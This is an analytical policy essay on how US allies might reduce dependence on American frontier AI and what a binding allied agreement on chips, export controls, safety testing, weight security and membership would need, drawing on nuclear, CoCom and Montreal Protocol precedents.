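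A coalition's main purpose would be to share the punishment. Suppose five allies demand guaranteed access, which is worth 6 to each, and Washington can respond with tariffs that cost its targets 20 in total:

| Allies still in the coalition | Cost to each | Gain to each if the demand succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 4 | 2 |
| Four | 5 | 1 |
| Three | 6.7 | −0.7 |

The coalition of five can survive losing one member but not two. Washington can therefore break it by offering two members a private deal worth slightly more than the small gain they expect from staying. These numbers are invented, but any group whose members can settle separately has this weakness.

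Allies' record of standing up to Washington together isn't promising. When the Trump administration put 50% tariffs on Brazil over the trial of its former president Jair Bolsonaro, most American allies stayed silent (Taipei Times, 2026). Leicht doubts that South Korea, Japan or Britain would reliably join a project that Washington opposed. Without South Korea and Japan, a coalition would have lithography machines but no high-bandwidth memory.

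Winter-Levy finds that controlling some part of the supply chain is valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable in the dangerous ones. That is plausible if allies use this control quietly, because American officials may still consult a government before signing the next order even if it never threatens to stop shipments.

### Importing models under contract

Most allies will keep importing American AI whatever else they try, so it matters how they buy it. Ordinary subscriptions offer little protection, because the developer can change the price or withdraw a model. In the essay on imports, Leicht proposes national framework agreements instead. A country would host data centres for American companies in return for guaranteed access for its government and terms its businesses could rely on. OpenAI's agreements with individual countries are early examples, though most are too small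 to supply a whole economy.

Leicht separates the risks by how bad they are:

- The seller may raise prices or offer a worse product. Software that works with several companies' models makes it possible to leave.
- It may ration supply when chips are scarce, much as oil exporters do. Buyers can't stockpile AI, but they can spread their purchases over data centres in different countries.
- Access may end altogether. A country can then fall back on a weaker model under allied control, and on secure computers of its own for defence and other essential work.

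The agreements can't remove the last risk, because an export order overrides any contract. Hosting the model domestically still helps, because the chips stay in the country after the American model stops running on them. A government could use them to run an open-weight model the same week, while a customer who had only bought access to a data centre in Virginia would have to find chips first.

Forethought argues that hosting would also benefit the AI companies, since computers and customers abroad would strengthen them against their own government. It suggests that middle powers buy shares in the developers once those companies go public. As shareholders, these countries would benefit if AI profits went mostly to American companies, but they couldn't overrule a Commerce Department letter.

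Governments can do more to attract data centres by approving grid connections quickly than by offering subsidies. In a financial model by the Carnegie Endowment, the time it takes to get electricity affects returns more than energy prices or tax incentives do. A one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life.

### Adoption as a strategy

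A country with slightly worse models may still gain more from AI than one with the best, if its companies use them better. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that the race to use AI well is the one in which middle powers can compete and even lead. Leicht's proposals include more flexible labour markets, so that workers can move to tasks where people are still better than AI. He accepts that this is politically frightening, but argues that companies which keep everyone in place will lose to faster competitors and then dismiss far more people.

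The Belgian author Jo Caudron reaches a similar conclusion. His *Why Europe must step out of this AI race* responds to *Europe 2031*, a widely discussed scenario from June 2026 in which the EU nearly breaks apart because it invested too little in AI. Caudron argues that Europe needs the most useful models, which needn't be the most powerful, and that no superpower could use AI to dominate others without bringing down the world order it depends on. The first argument is sound if the frontier premium stays small. In the second, Caudron underestimates lesser uses of power, since Washington cut off foreign users in June without doing much damage to the world order.

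Brookings suggests concentrating on AI for critical infrastructure, transport, health care and similar fields, where buyers care more about reliability and legal control than about price. Governments would pool resources for whatever needs scale, buy from one another's companies, and keep control of how they use the results. This is much more modest than creating a frontier developer, and the countries could begin with existing budgets.

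Adopting American AI widely strengthens an ally's bargaining position only if the ally can change suppliers. American companies don't want to lose a customer that uses their AI everywhere, but that customer would also suffer most from a cut-off. Its losses would begin immediately, while a developer with customers elsewhere could wait.

### Caffarra's objection to "middle power leverage"

The competition economist Cristina Caffarra thinks contracts of this kind would make Europe's position worse. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), she criticizes a later proposal by Leicht, in which American developers would supply the models and European manufacturers would contribute factories, data and expertise. Leicht expects each side to need the other too much to cheat.

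Caffarra asks who would end up with the profits. In her view, whoever controls the computing power and the models will control the combined system, whatever the contract says about fair shares. Europe already lost control of its cloud computing to American companies. Joint ventures with the same companies would move the dependence "from the cloud into the factory", and European taxpayers might subsidise it. She also rejects the term "middle power" for Europe, because she thinks it casts Europeans as supplicants before negotiations start.

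Her argument about incentives is persuasive. A manufacturer can't take back what a model has learned from its data, while the developer can reconsider access at any time. So the European manufacturer has the most leverage before the deal and less each year afterwards. Manufacturers could slow this loss with contracts that keep their data on their own computers and bar suppliers from training general models on it, and by regularly testing a second supplier's model. A small parts maker in Bavaria may not have the lawyers or engineers to do this.

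Caffarra also questions who pays for the research behind such proposals. Leicht discloses that he co-wrote a report for the Foundation for American Innovation on how the United States could export more AI to its allies. That connection is a reason to check his reasoning, but he has also published the most detailed plan for doing without American models.

She proposes instead that Europe build its own AI stack, starting with computing power. This would end the dependence if it worked, but it would involve the same costs and delays as the pooled developer, and the chips would still be American. In the meantime, European companies would have to compete using whatever AI they could get. Her criticism is most useful for deciding which terms to refuse.

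### Chinese models as an alternative

Besides American models and their own, allies could use Chinese open-weight models. A ministry could download one and run it on its own computers. Its data would stay in the country, and neither Beijing nor Washington could switch the copy off. Many American start-ups already use such models, according to Abecassis and colleagues.

But a copy of a model becomes outdated, and nobody has promised a newer one. Leicht thinks China might stop publishing its best models once other countries rely on them. Chinese security agencies might also object to releasing models that are good at hacking, just as American ones do. Users would have to check for weak safeguards and hidden flaws, which are hard to find in a trained model. They would also still mostly need American chips to run the model well.

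Downloading published Chinese weights doesn't speed up Chinese research, so it wouldn't by itself shorten the democratic lead in months. The damage to that lead would come through money and politics. American companies would lose sales that help pay for their next models, and if allies moved on to paid Chinese services, Chinese developers would gain that revenue.

The political effect could be larger. An ally restricts exports of chipmaking tools to slow Chinese AI, but if its own hospitals and factories run on Chinese models, slowing those models also hurts its own economy. Widespread use of Chinese models could therefore lead a government to value the delay less without anyone deciding to change sides, and a joint ban can collapse when this happens in just one supplier country.

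Leicht thinks America should remain the preferred partner, though he accepts that some middle powers will do well by playing the United States and China off against each other. Chatham House, the British think tank, describes the attractions of alignment with one superpower as stability and speed. However, the partner may have to accept the superpower's standards and has little room to manoeuvre if the superpower's priorities change. These drawbacks apply to alignment with China at least as much as with the United States. For most democracies, a downloaded Chinese model makes sense as an emergency backup but not as the basis for public services.

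### What governments did in 2026

Governments have so far tried several of these strategies on a small scale. In February, Deutsche Telekom opened an Industrial AI Cloud in Munich to reduce Germany's reliance on American providers. It took six months to plan and build, compared with the usual 12 to 24, according to DW's *Germany bets on industrial AI to rival US and China* (2026). Europe can evidently build quickly when one company is in charge. But the centre uses up to 10,000 chips from Nvidia, an American company.

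Canada has put the most political effort into joint action. At Davos in January, Mark Carney urged middle powers to work together so that they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", the latter being the giant cloud companies. He favours different coalitions for different problems over one fixed bloc. His government inherited a C$2 billion programme for AI computing power, begun in 2024, which amounts to less than 1% of Leicht's estimate.

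Canada's closest new ties are with Europe. At a summit in Brussels in June 2025, Canada and the EU signed a security and defence partnership, and that December they agreed a memorandum on AI. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* reports that Canada has since become the first country outside the EU to join SAFE, the EU's joint programme for buying weapons. Membership lets Canadian companies bid for European defence contracts and gives both sides practice in joint buying, which Brookings wants to extend to AI.

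Britain is trying to lead the middle powers while staying close to Washington. In April, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said Britain would work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security, Reuters reported. In September, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, used his first speech to the United Nations to announce an AI defence partnership with the United States and call for global AI rules, which President Trump rejects (Stan, 2026, in *'Rise to this moment'*).

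On 13 October, Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists sharing information on frontier risks, coordinating evaluations and possibly exchanging staff. These measures would help both countries assess a replacement model quickly if they had to change suppliers, though they would not provide one.

Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need for cooperation and that Britain should help advance it. Britain is well placed to do this because its AI Security Institute has expertise that other governments want. But Leicht also thinks Britain is the ally most likely to accept a separate American offer. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* argues that the government's taskforce should make Britain's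 access valuable to Washington and the AI companies, and prepare for losing it. If Britain made its access valuable to them, it would have less reason to take risks for a coalition.

Britain can also use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek safeguards against losing control of AI. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) stresses that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. Middle powers can agree on tests and emergency plans among themselves, but they can't slow the race to build frontier AI because they aren't competing in it.

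The columnist Gideon Rachman doubts the idea of a middle-power bloc. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), he warns that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. The governments that talk most about autonomy have not budgeted anything close to the cost of a frontier developer, which supports his view.

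### Whether allied capacity weakens the coalition

Most of these fallbacks seem to make it easier for allies to keep relying on American AI, though American officials might see every one as money spent on leaving. An ally that can get by for some months without American models can take the risk of depending on them in normal times. Even a weaker model of its own limits what Washington can demand in return for access, which eases the commitment problem. Without a fallback, a prudent government would keep American AI out of its most important services.

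This would leave the United States with less leverage in disputes with allies over tariffs or territory. But a lead over China depends on chip controls that allies help to enforce, not on that leverage, and allies are more likely to keep enforcing the controls in a partnership they could leave.

It is harder to judge whether allies should pool their resources to create a frontier developer. It would compete with American companies for scarce Nvidia chips, and China could try to steal its weights too. Another competitor might also make everyone more reluctant to slow down for safety. On the other hand, the best models would no longer all be under one president's control, and allied voters would have some say over at least one of them. If the project matched the American frontier, democracies would keep their lead even if Washington made a bad decision. A project led by the United States, which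 the researcher Haydn Belfield has proposed, would avoid the duplication but leave the United States with more control over the best models.

Allies can act before settling that question. Chips on their own soil, software that can switch between models and a maintained fallback model would help in each of Carnegie's scenarios, and they cost far less than $500 billion. If Washington then suspended access for another 18 days, a hospital in Rotterdam would still be able to use AI, though with a worse model.

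## What a working agreement among allies would have to contain

Fallback models would soften the effects of another American suspension, but they wouldn't prevent one or settle the dispute over ASML's sales. To do either, allies would need to make binding commitments to one another, which they have avoided so far. At the G7 lunch in June 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that Canada agreed, but nothing binding followed. The San Francisco Declaration of November imposed no immediate trade restrictions either, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*.

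### The main designs

Members of Amodei's coalition would share chips and chipmaking tools and deny them to adversaries, coordinate their safety rules, spread AI's economic benefits, defend one another with AI, refuse to use it for repression, and help one another if it destroys many jobs. The benefits of joining and the disadvantages of staying out should both grow steadily. Yet each nation would keep full authority over its own affairs, so the Dutch government could keep licensing sales that the coalition wanted to stop. Amodei doesn't explain how members would agree on controls, punish breaches or leave the coalition.

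Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a paper from the University of Cambridge, describes four institutions that would reinforce one another:

- National rules would make developers notify their government before a very large training run, and later perhaps get its approval.
- An International AI Agency would set common standards and check compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear materials.
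- Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's standards.
- A joint project, led by the United States, would train frontier models with allies and companies.

Access to chips is the incentive in all four. It's a strong one because chips become outdated too quickly for a country to stockpile them. But it works mainly on countries that import chips. The United States designs most of them, so it would have much less to fear from losing access.

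A smaller successor to CoCom would include only the states that supply the critical machines and parts: the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. In *COCOM's Daughter?* (2022), Kevin Wolf, a former American export control official, and Emily Weinstein argued that close allies needed a new control regime with a broader purpose than the existing ones. Taiwan's membership would be awkward because most of the others don't recognise it as a state. The World Trade Organization solved the same problem in 2002 by admitting Taiwan as a "separate customs territory".

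The United States and Britain already have a much narrower arrangement. Under their April 2024 memorandum, their AI safety institutes share information, work together on evaluations and exchange staff (US Department of Commerce, *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*).

| Design | Members | Duties | Benefits | Enforcement | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's coalition | Like-minded democracies, then any state that meets its standards | Deny chips and tools to adversaries, test models, reject AI repression | Chips, tools, shared growth, mutual defence | None stated | None stated |
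| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | US allies, probably without China | Regulate large training runs, admit monitors, track chips | Permission to import advanced chips | Loss of imports until the country complies | The leaver would lose its chip supply |
| Belfield's joint project | The US, democratic allies and companies | Money, talent, energy, strict security | Access to the models, with the US first | The US takes the final decisions | At any time |
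| Successor to CoCom | Supplier states | Refuse sales that another member opposes | Assurance that no member takes a sale another gave up | National customs and courts | Depends on the text |
| US–British memorandum | Two governments | Joint testing, staff exchanges | Better evaluations | None | At any time |

*The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus* (Giambertoni, 2026), a RAND study, offers a useful standard for judging agreements among allies. It defines a strategic partnership as one that is formal and durable, gives each side something it couldn't efficiently get alone, and provides some protection from short-term politics. It finds that the United States and Europe have not built such a partnership for AI. Protection from short-term politics is the hardest condition to meet, and the United States has failed to meet it before with its closest ally.

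### The nuclear promises to Britain

In August 1943, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement, which brought British scientists into the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme. A year later they agreed that full cooperation would continue after the war unless both governments ended it. They kept both agreements secret. Few members of Congress knew of them when Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 (the McMahon Act), which barred sharing nuclear weapons information with any foreign country, including Britain.

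The British government decided in January 1947 to build its own atomic bomb. It tested one in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In 1958 Congress amended the law to allow sharing with allies that had made "substantial progress" in developing nuclear weapons, and only Britain qualified. The two governments signed a Mutual Defence Agreement that July, and it is still in force. Under its original terms, either government could stop the exchange of information on its own only after ten years, or at the end of any five-year term after that, and had to give at least a year's notice.

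The wartime promise failed because it bound a president but not Congress. With AI, the risk is that a promise would not bind the president's officials, so a reliable one would need a law that does. Britain regained access only after showing that it could manage without it, which supports the case for allies to keep some capability of their own.

Even the 1958 agreement left Britain dependent. In 1960 the British government cancelled its own missile, Blue Streak, and planned to buy the American Skybolt. Two years later the Americans cancelled Skybolt because of its cost and failed tests. President Kennedy offered Polaris submarine missiles instead, but he could have refused. An ally that closes its own AI developer in return for access would be similarly dependent. A promise that covers only today's models would protect it for a few months at most.

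The comparison with Britain is too encouraging. Britain went 12 years without full access, but the technology's basic principles hadn't changed by the time it regained that access. AI can change a great deal in 12 months. British scientists had also worked at Los Alamos and brought home much of what they had learned, while a customer who uses Mythos over the internet learns very little about how to build it.

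### Seven requirements

The disputes over models, machines and tests each show something an agreement would have to provide. Each of the seven requirements could be copied from an existing law or treaty, but none of the designs meets all of them.

| Requirement | Existing legal model | Main concession | Designs that supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access that nobody can withdraw at will | US–British nuclear agreement of 1958 | The president gives up immediate, open-ended suspensions | None. Belfield's joint project provides access but leaves control with the US |
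| Joint decisions on controls | CoCom's consent rule | The US stops overruling members, and toolmaking states accept limits on sales they would allow | Successor to CoCom |
| Compensation for lost sales | US payments to phone companies that remove Chinese equipment | Countries that gain from a ban help pay for it | None |
| Shared licensing and enforcement data | "No-undercut" rule of the Nuclear Suppliers Group | Governments disclose refusals, and companies disclose customers | Successor to CoCom; Belfield's chip agreement |
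| Mutually recognised safety tests | US–EU aviation safety agreement | Regulators accept some foreign findings | Belfield's agency; Amodei's coalition in part |
| Protection of model weights | Treaties on protecting classified military information | Developers accept costly security and vetting | Belfield's joint project; Amodei's coalition in part |
| A membership standard | Statute of the Council of Europe | Every member, including the US, accepts outside judgement | Amodei's coalition, without a procedure |

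### Guaranteed access

Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* shows how far trust had fallen by July 2026, even in Britain. To satisfy such critics, a guarantee would need at least three terms. Allied customers would get the same models as comparable American customers, on the same day. Ending the arrangement would require a year's notice. In an emergency, the US government could still suspend a model immediately, but it would have to do so for Americans and allies alike. The suspension would lapse after perhaps two weeks unless Congress or a joint panel extended it.

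Equal treatment is probably the most valuable of these terms, because any suspension would also affect American customers, who would then have reason to oppose it alongside allies. It would also have made it harder to lift the June order in stages, starting with American organisations.

Congress has limited presidents in this way before. In 1985, after the dispute over the Soviet gas pipeline, it restricted their power to break existing export contracts for foreign policy reasons. That law did not cover national security controls, the kind the Commerce Department used against Anthropic's models. A useful guarantee would have to cover them, and any president will resist that part most.

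In 2024 the United States also exempted most defence trade with Australia and Britain from licensing, after both had tightened their own export laws. So Washington will sometimes give up case-by-case decisions if an ally adopts strict enough rules. But privileged legal status alone isn't enough. American law counts Britain, Australia and Canada as part of the US defence industrial base, yet the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, finds that much of the relevant cooperation takes place without reference to that status.

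Belfield's joint project would give allies a different kind of access, as partners who had paid for the model. He compares it to the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allied money and industry. The F-35 also shows that paying does not guarantee access. Washington expelled Turkey from the programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air defence system, although Turkey had invested more than a billion dollars. Allies in Belfield's project could object or leave, but they would have no vote, and leaving would hurt the United States only if the project still needed what they supplied.

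### Joint decisions and payment for lost sales

CoCom's veto was useful for stopping sales but made the lists hard to update, so a successor could have one rule for sales and another for updating the list. Any one member could block the sale of a listed tool, four of the five members could add an item, and each item would come off the list after three years unless the members renewed it.

Under such rules the United States would have to stop applying its own controls to machines that other members make and export. The MATCH Act would partly do this by exempting allies with equivalent rules, but Congress would decide what counts as equivalent. If the agreement covered chips as well as tools, the United States would also have to make a harder concession, giving the Dutch and Japanese governments a vote on Nvidia's sales of H200s to China. Washington asks the Dutch to accept a similar say over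 their exports, but it's difficult to imagine the present administration accepting one over its own.

Compensation for lost sales would make agreement easier. Giambertoni considers the limits on ASML's sales to China necessary, but notes that they put pressure on the revenue that funds its research, which benefits American AI companies. The amounts look manageable. If new controls reduced ASML's yearly sales by €6 billion, the middle of Morningstar's estimate, and half of that would have remained after manufacturing costs, the company would lose €3 billion a year. Selling two-thirds of the machines to other customers would reduce the loss to about €1 billion, roughly a twentieth of the Oxford blueprint's estimate for the cost of one leading computing cluster in 2028.

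Congress has already paid for a security measure of this kind. It gave American phone companies $1.9 billion in 2020 to replace equipment from Huawei and ZTE, and added about $3 billion in 2024. Paying a profitable Dutch company would be much less popular. Members could instead fund shared research on the next generation of machines, or promise to buy a minimum number of them. The payments should shrink over time and depend on audited losses, or companies would have a reason to exaggerate their lost sales.

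In December 2025, President Trump said the government would take a 25% share of H200 sales to China. Using that money for the fund would be a mistake, because the fund would then depend on the exports that the agreement is supposed to limit.

### Shared records and chip tracking

A buyer refused by one ally can often try another. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which controls exports of nuclear equipment, therefore tell one another about refusals and are supposed to consult before approving essentially the same sale. The Wassenaar Arrangement has a weaker rule, which requires only a notice after approval. Allies could quickly adopt the stronger rule for AI, because it leaves the final decision with each government.

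Belfield proposes a registry that would track each advanced chip from the factory to its destruction. He thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start it: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The last registered holder would be responsible for a missing chip, so sellers would have a reason to check their buyers.

Inspectors wouldn't need to see every chip. If a fraction f of the registered chips is missing and they look for n chips at random, the chance of discovering at least one gap is

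1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Suppose smugglers have taken 100,000 chips, enough for a frontier project, out of 10 million in the registry. Then 1% of the registered chips are missing, and about 300 checks would find at least one missing chip 95% of the time. The checks would have to be random and unannounced, and would work only where governments let inspectors in. Finding a missing chip would start an investigation, but it wouldn't show where the smuggled chips were.

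Chips can also help to prove where they are. A server sends a coded message to the chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within two milliseconds must be within 200 kilometres of it. A reply from Shanghai would take more than 35 milliseconds. A slow reply may have an innocent cause, such as a busy network, but no reply can travel faster than light. The chip must hold a secret key that smugglers can't extract.

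A shared registry would require concessions from companies, whose customer lists are commercially valuable, and from governments that don't want allies to know whom they investigate. Allied companies might also fear that American officials would pass their data to American competitors. A registry run by a joint office, with penalties for leaks, would be easier to accept than one run by the Commerce Department.

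### Safety tests and secure weights

Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, and aviation has a working system of mutual recognition. Since 2011, American and European regulators have accepted many of each other's findings when they certify a plane. This depends on trust, and regulators can accept less of each other's work when trust weakens. After two Boeing 737 Max planes crashed, European regulators made their own assessment instead of relying on the American one, and let the plane fly again about two months later than the Americans did.

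Something similar could work for AI. The institutes would agree on tests for a few dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and each would accept the others' results unless it found a specific fault. Each government would still decide whether a given result was good enough for release, so the allies wouldn't need to adopt the same law. Giambertoni finds that only two projects, compatible testing standards and a more resilient supply of lithography machines, would be beneficial in all four of the AI futures she examines.

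The European Commission would have to accept some American or British findings instead of making its own demands. The US government would have to give British and European testers access before release, and let them report bad results about American companies. Britain would need a legal right to test, because other countries can't rely on results that a company may refuse to provide.

To reduce the risk of theft during outside testing, RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* includes a matrix of access types and their security risks, and recommends time limits on access. A tester who only asks a model questions would need far fewer precautions than one who works with the model's weights.

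Belfield uses a scale of five security levels. In September 2024 no company had reached the third, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The top two, meant to defend against states, could require background checks on employees' families and finances, and could require employees to work in windowless rooms without personal phones. A company is unlikely to accept this alone, because it would lose staff to competitors and fall behind them. RAND sets out several ways to require it of every company, including government-enforced standards and an authorisation that developers would need before selling to federal agencies. A common minimum would matter most if allies hosted copies of the weights, since a thief would choose the least secure site.

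### Who may join

Amodei would begin with ideologically aligned democracies and require every member to reject AI-powered repression and adopt legal safeguards against it. Pax Silica has no such requirement. Of the agreement's terms, this one is the most likely to embarrass the founders, because V-Dem no longer classes the United States as a liberal democracy. A strict standard based on such ratings would exclude the country that has the frontier models.

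A standard for how governments use AI would be more practical than one for their whole political systems. For example, members might have to ban mass AI surveillance of their own population without a court order, and let outside inspectors check that they comply. Qatar could meet that standard without holding elections, though it might choose not to. The United States could fail it, since its agencies can buy Americans' data in bulk and analyse it.

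The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, shows that expulsion can work. Its statute requires members to respect the rule of law and human rights, and lets ministers suspend or remove those that don't. They expelled Russia in March 2022, but only after 26 years of membership that included two wars in Chechnya. Governments hesitate to expel a powerful partner, and an AI coalition would hesitate even more to expel its only supplier of frontier models. Smaller penalties, such as losing a vote or a place in joint projects, would be easier to impose.

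### Ryan's objection

An agreement could meet all seven requirements and still leave out most of the world. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, an essay for the Toda Peace Institute, Ryan (2026) argues that this is a serious flaw, because a biological weapon designed with AI or a model that escapes control would endanger members and non-members alike. A closed coalition struggles to provide the verification and legitimacy that effective rules need. Verification means being able to see what is happening wherever the risk is, and legitimacy means that the people expected to obey the rules have helped to write them.

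He adds that developing countries appear in Amodei's plan only as recipients of benefits, although many have weak cyber defences and hospitals that couldn't cope with a sudden epidemic. Democracies also weaken their claim to set the rules if they write those rules without the people affected.

Ryan proposes that the United Nations General Assembly begin work on verification before the next big jump in AI capability. The countries most at risk would help set standards for testing and reporting. Experts would draw on arms control to design inspections that work between rivals. A body with broader membership than any coalition could then work with the UN and regional organisations to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

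The point about verification is hard to answer because inspectors could examine every data centre in allied countries without learning what a Chinese developer was about to release as an open-weight model. AISI found that recent open-weight models had the cyber abilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

Ryan's institutional remedy is less convincing. He recalls that talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft after a decade of work. Belfield notes that American drug companies had lobbied against inspections in the 1990s because they feared for their trade secrets. AI developers have at least as much to protect. Ryan sensibly concludes that governments should start designing inspections early, but better design wouldn't by itself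 persuade the United States or China to give an international body power over their best models. The Trump administration has already rejected global governance of AI.

Many other governments want something closer to Ryan's plan. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The November *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) states that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

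### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty can teach

Ryan and Belfield both appeal to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Ryan because he admires its breadth and Belfield because it links trade to inspections. Belfield's chip agreement copies the rule in Article III, which allows members to export nuclear material, or equipment for producing it, to countries without nuclear weapons only under IAEA safeguards.

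An agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union made the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty possible. In August 1967 the two rivals presented identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva, with the article on inspections left blank because they hadn't settled it. Countries without the bomb then won stronger promises on civilian nuclear technology and disarmament, which helped make the treaty acceptable to them. An AI treaty would probably also need the main rivals to agree first, and then changes to win over other countries.

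Nuclear inspections also took a long time to develop. The IAEA opened in 1957 with rules that covered only research reactors and small power plants, and it did not agree on a model for full inspections until the early 1970s. Even then, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons now, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. American defence guarantees helped, because they gave Japan and West Germany less reason to build a bomb.

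Chips, like enriched uranium, are scarce and hard to make, and their supply chain is even more concentrated. But a trained model is a file that a thief can copy, and its abilities become cheaper to reproduce over time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma 2026), another RAND study, models how falling costs steadily increase the number of actors for whom a dangerous capability is worth acquiring. If the cost falls threefold a year, a capability that costs $100 million today will cost about $11 million in two years and $1.2 million in four. By then, the people who want it may need so few chips that no registry would reveal them.

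A chip agreement would therefore delay the spread of frontier capabilities but couldn't keep them scarce for decades. Its members would have to use the delay to prepare, for example by repairing software and stockpiling vaccines. Chips also have far more peaceful uses than highly enriched uranium, so denying them to a country harms it more and creates more resentment.

### Whether a coalition can grow

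Amodei would address exclusion by having the coalition admit any country that met its standards, and ideally the whole world eventually. The best precedent is probably the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Two dozen countries signed it at first. It restricted trade with countries outside, which gave them a reason to join, but China and India held back until richer members agreed in 1990 to pay for switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every country now belongs.

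The Montreal Protocol's combination of pressure, payment and a standard anyone can meet is close to what Amodei describes. But nobody designed the protocol to weaken a particular country. CoCom did have that purpose, and it never let the countries it targeted join. China's government would probably regard a ban on AI-powered repression as an attack on its rule, so it is unlikely to join on Amodei's terms.

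Growth among undecided countries is more plausible, but current American policy makes it harder. In August 2026 Stanciuc reported on a draft American letter warning 35 governments that had signed Pax Silica or the statement on AI opportunities that they couldn't also join China's rival AI framework. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, which made outsiders choose whether to meet a standard, the letter would make countries choose between the United States and China. A country that trades heavily with both might choose neither.

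Much of the conflict between Ryan and Amodei disappears if different groups do different jobs. The Hoover Institution proposes three circles of cooperation. Five suppliers could control machine exports, a larger group of democracies could share models and test results, and any country, including China, could join in reporting accidents and developing inspections. Countries outside the inner circles would still have no say over who gets chips, but they would help write the rules meant to protect them.

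### Bargaining with China

A coalition could also negotiate with China without admitting it as a member. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that a longer American lead would allow more time for such talks and give the US more leverage in them. The same authors, writing for the think tank IFP, want Washington to use its existing AI dialogue with Beijing to draft guidelines for managing rapid growth in capabilities and to prepare ways to verify compliance. They cite a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

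The missile talks of the 1980s offer some support for bargaining from strength. In 1979 NATO decided to place new American missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate limits with the Soviet Union. Soviet negotiators walked out when the first missiles arrived in 1983. They returned in 1985, and the 1987 treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles on both sides, with on-site inspections. But the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, may have mattered as much as the missiles. The talks also stopped for more than a year, and a pause that long would use up the whole lead in AI that the United States is likely to have over China.

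China also has more leverage than the Soviet Union had. Its threat to restrict rare earths in October 2025 led to a truce within weeks, and the Soviet Union supplied nothing that Western factories needed as urgently. A Chinese concession on safety in return for chips or tools would be evidence that the coalition has leverage, but China has not made one yet. When the United States began to allow sales of H200 chips to China in January 2026, it did not ask for inspections or safety tests of Chinese models in exchange.

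Belfield's chip agreement at least gives the coalition something to offer, because China could regain access to advanced chips by accepting verified safeguards. But that access would shorten the lead. By the earlier formula, a doubling of China's compute would take three to six months off a lead of only five to eight. The agreement might still be worthwhile if inspections could stop both sides from racing to build systems they can't control.

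Small steps would be easier. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear tests at each other's sites to compare their methods, and two years later both governments ratified a treaty limiting the size of such tests. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites this Joint Verification Experiment as a precedent and finds that rivals could work together relatively safely on verification methods and shared protocols. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, likewise argue that limits on AI development can be verified and independently audited. American and Chinese engineers could begin by testing, in a data centre that contains no secrets, whether each side can confirm how much computing the other has done.

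Allies would want to know what Washington was offering on their behalf. A bilateral deal could trade away controls that the Dutch and Japanese had made sacrifices to support, or leave out European safety concerns entirely. During the missile talks, NATO had a special group in which American negotiators consulted the allies before and after each round. An AI coalition could set up almost the same kind of group. Its members would have a stronger claim to be consulted, because some of the machines under negotiation would be theirs.
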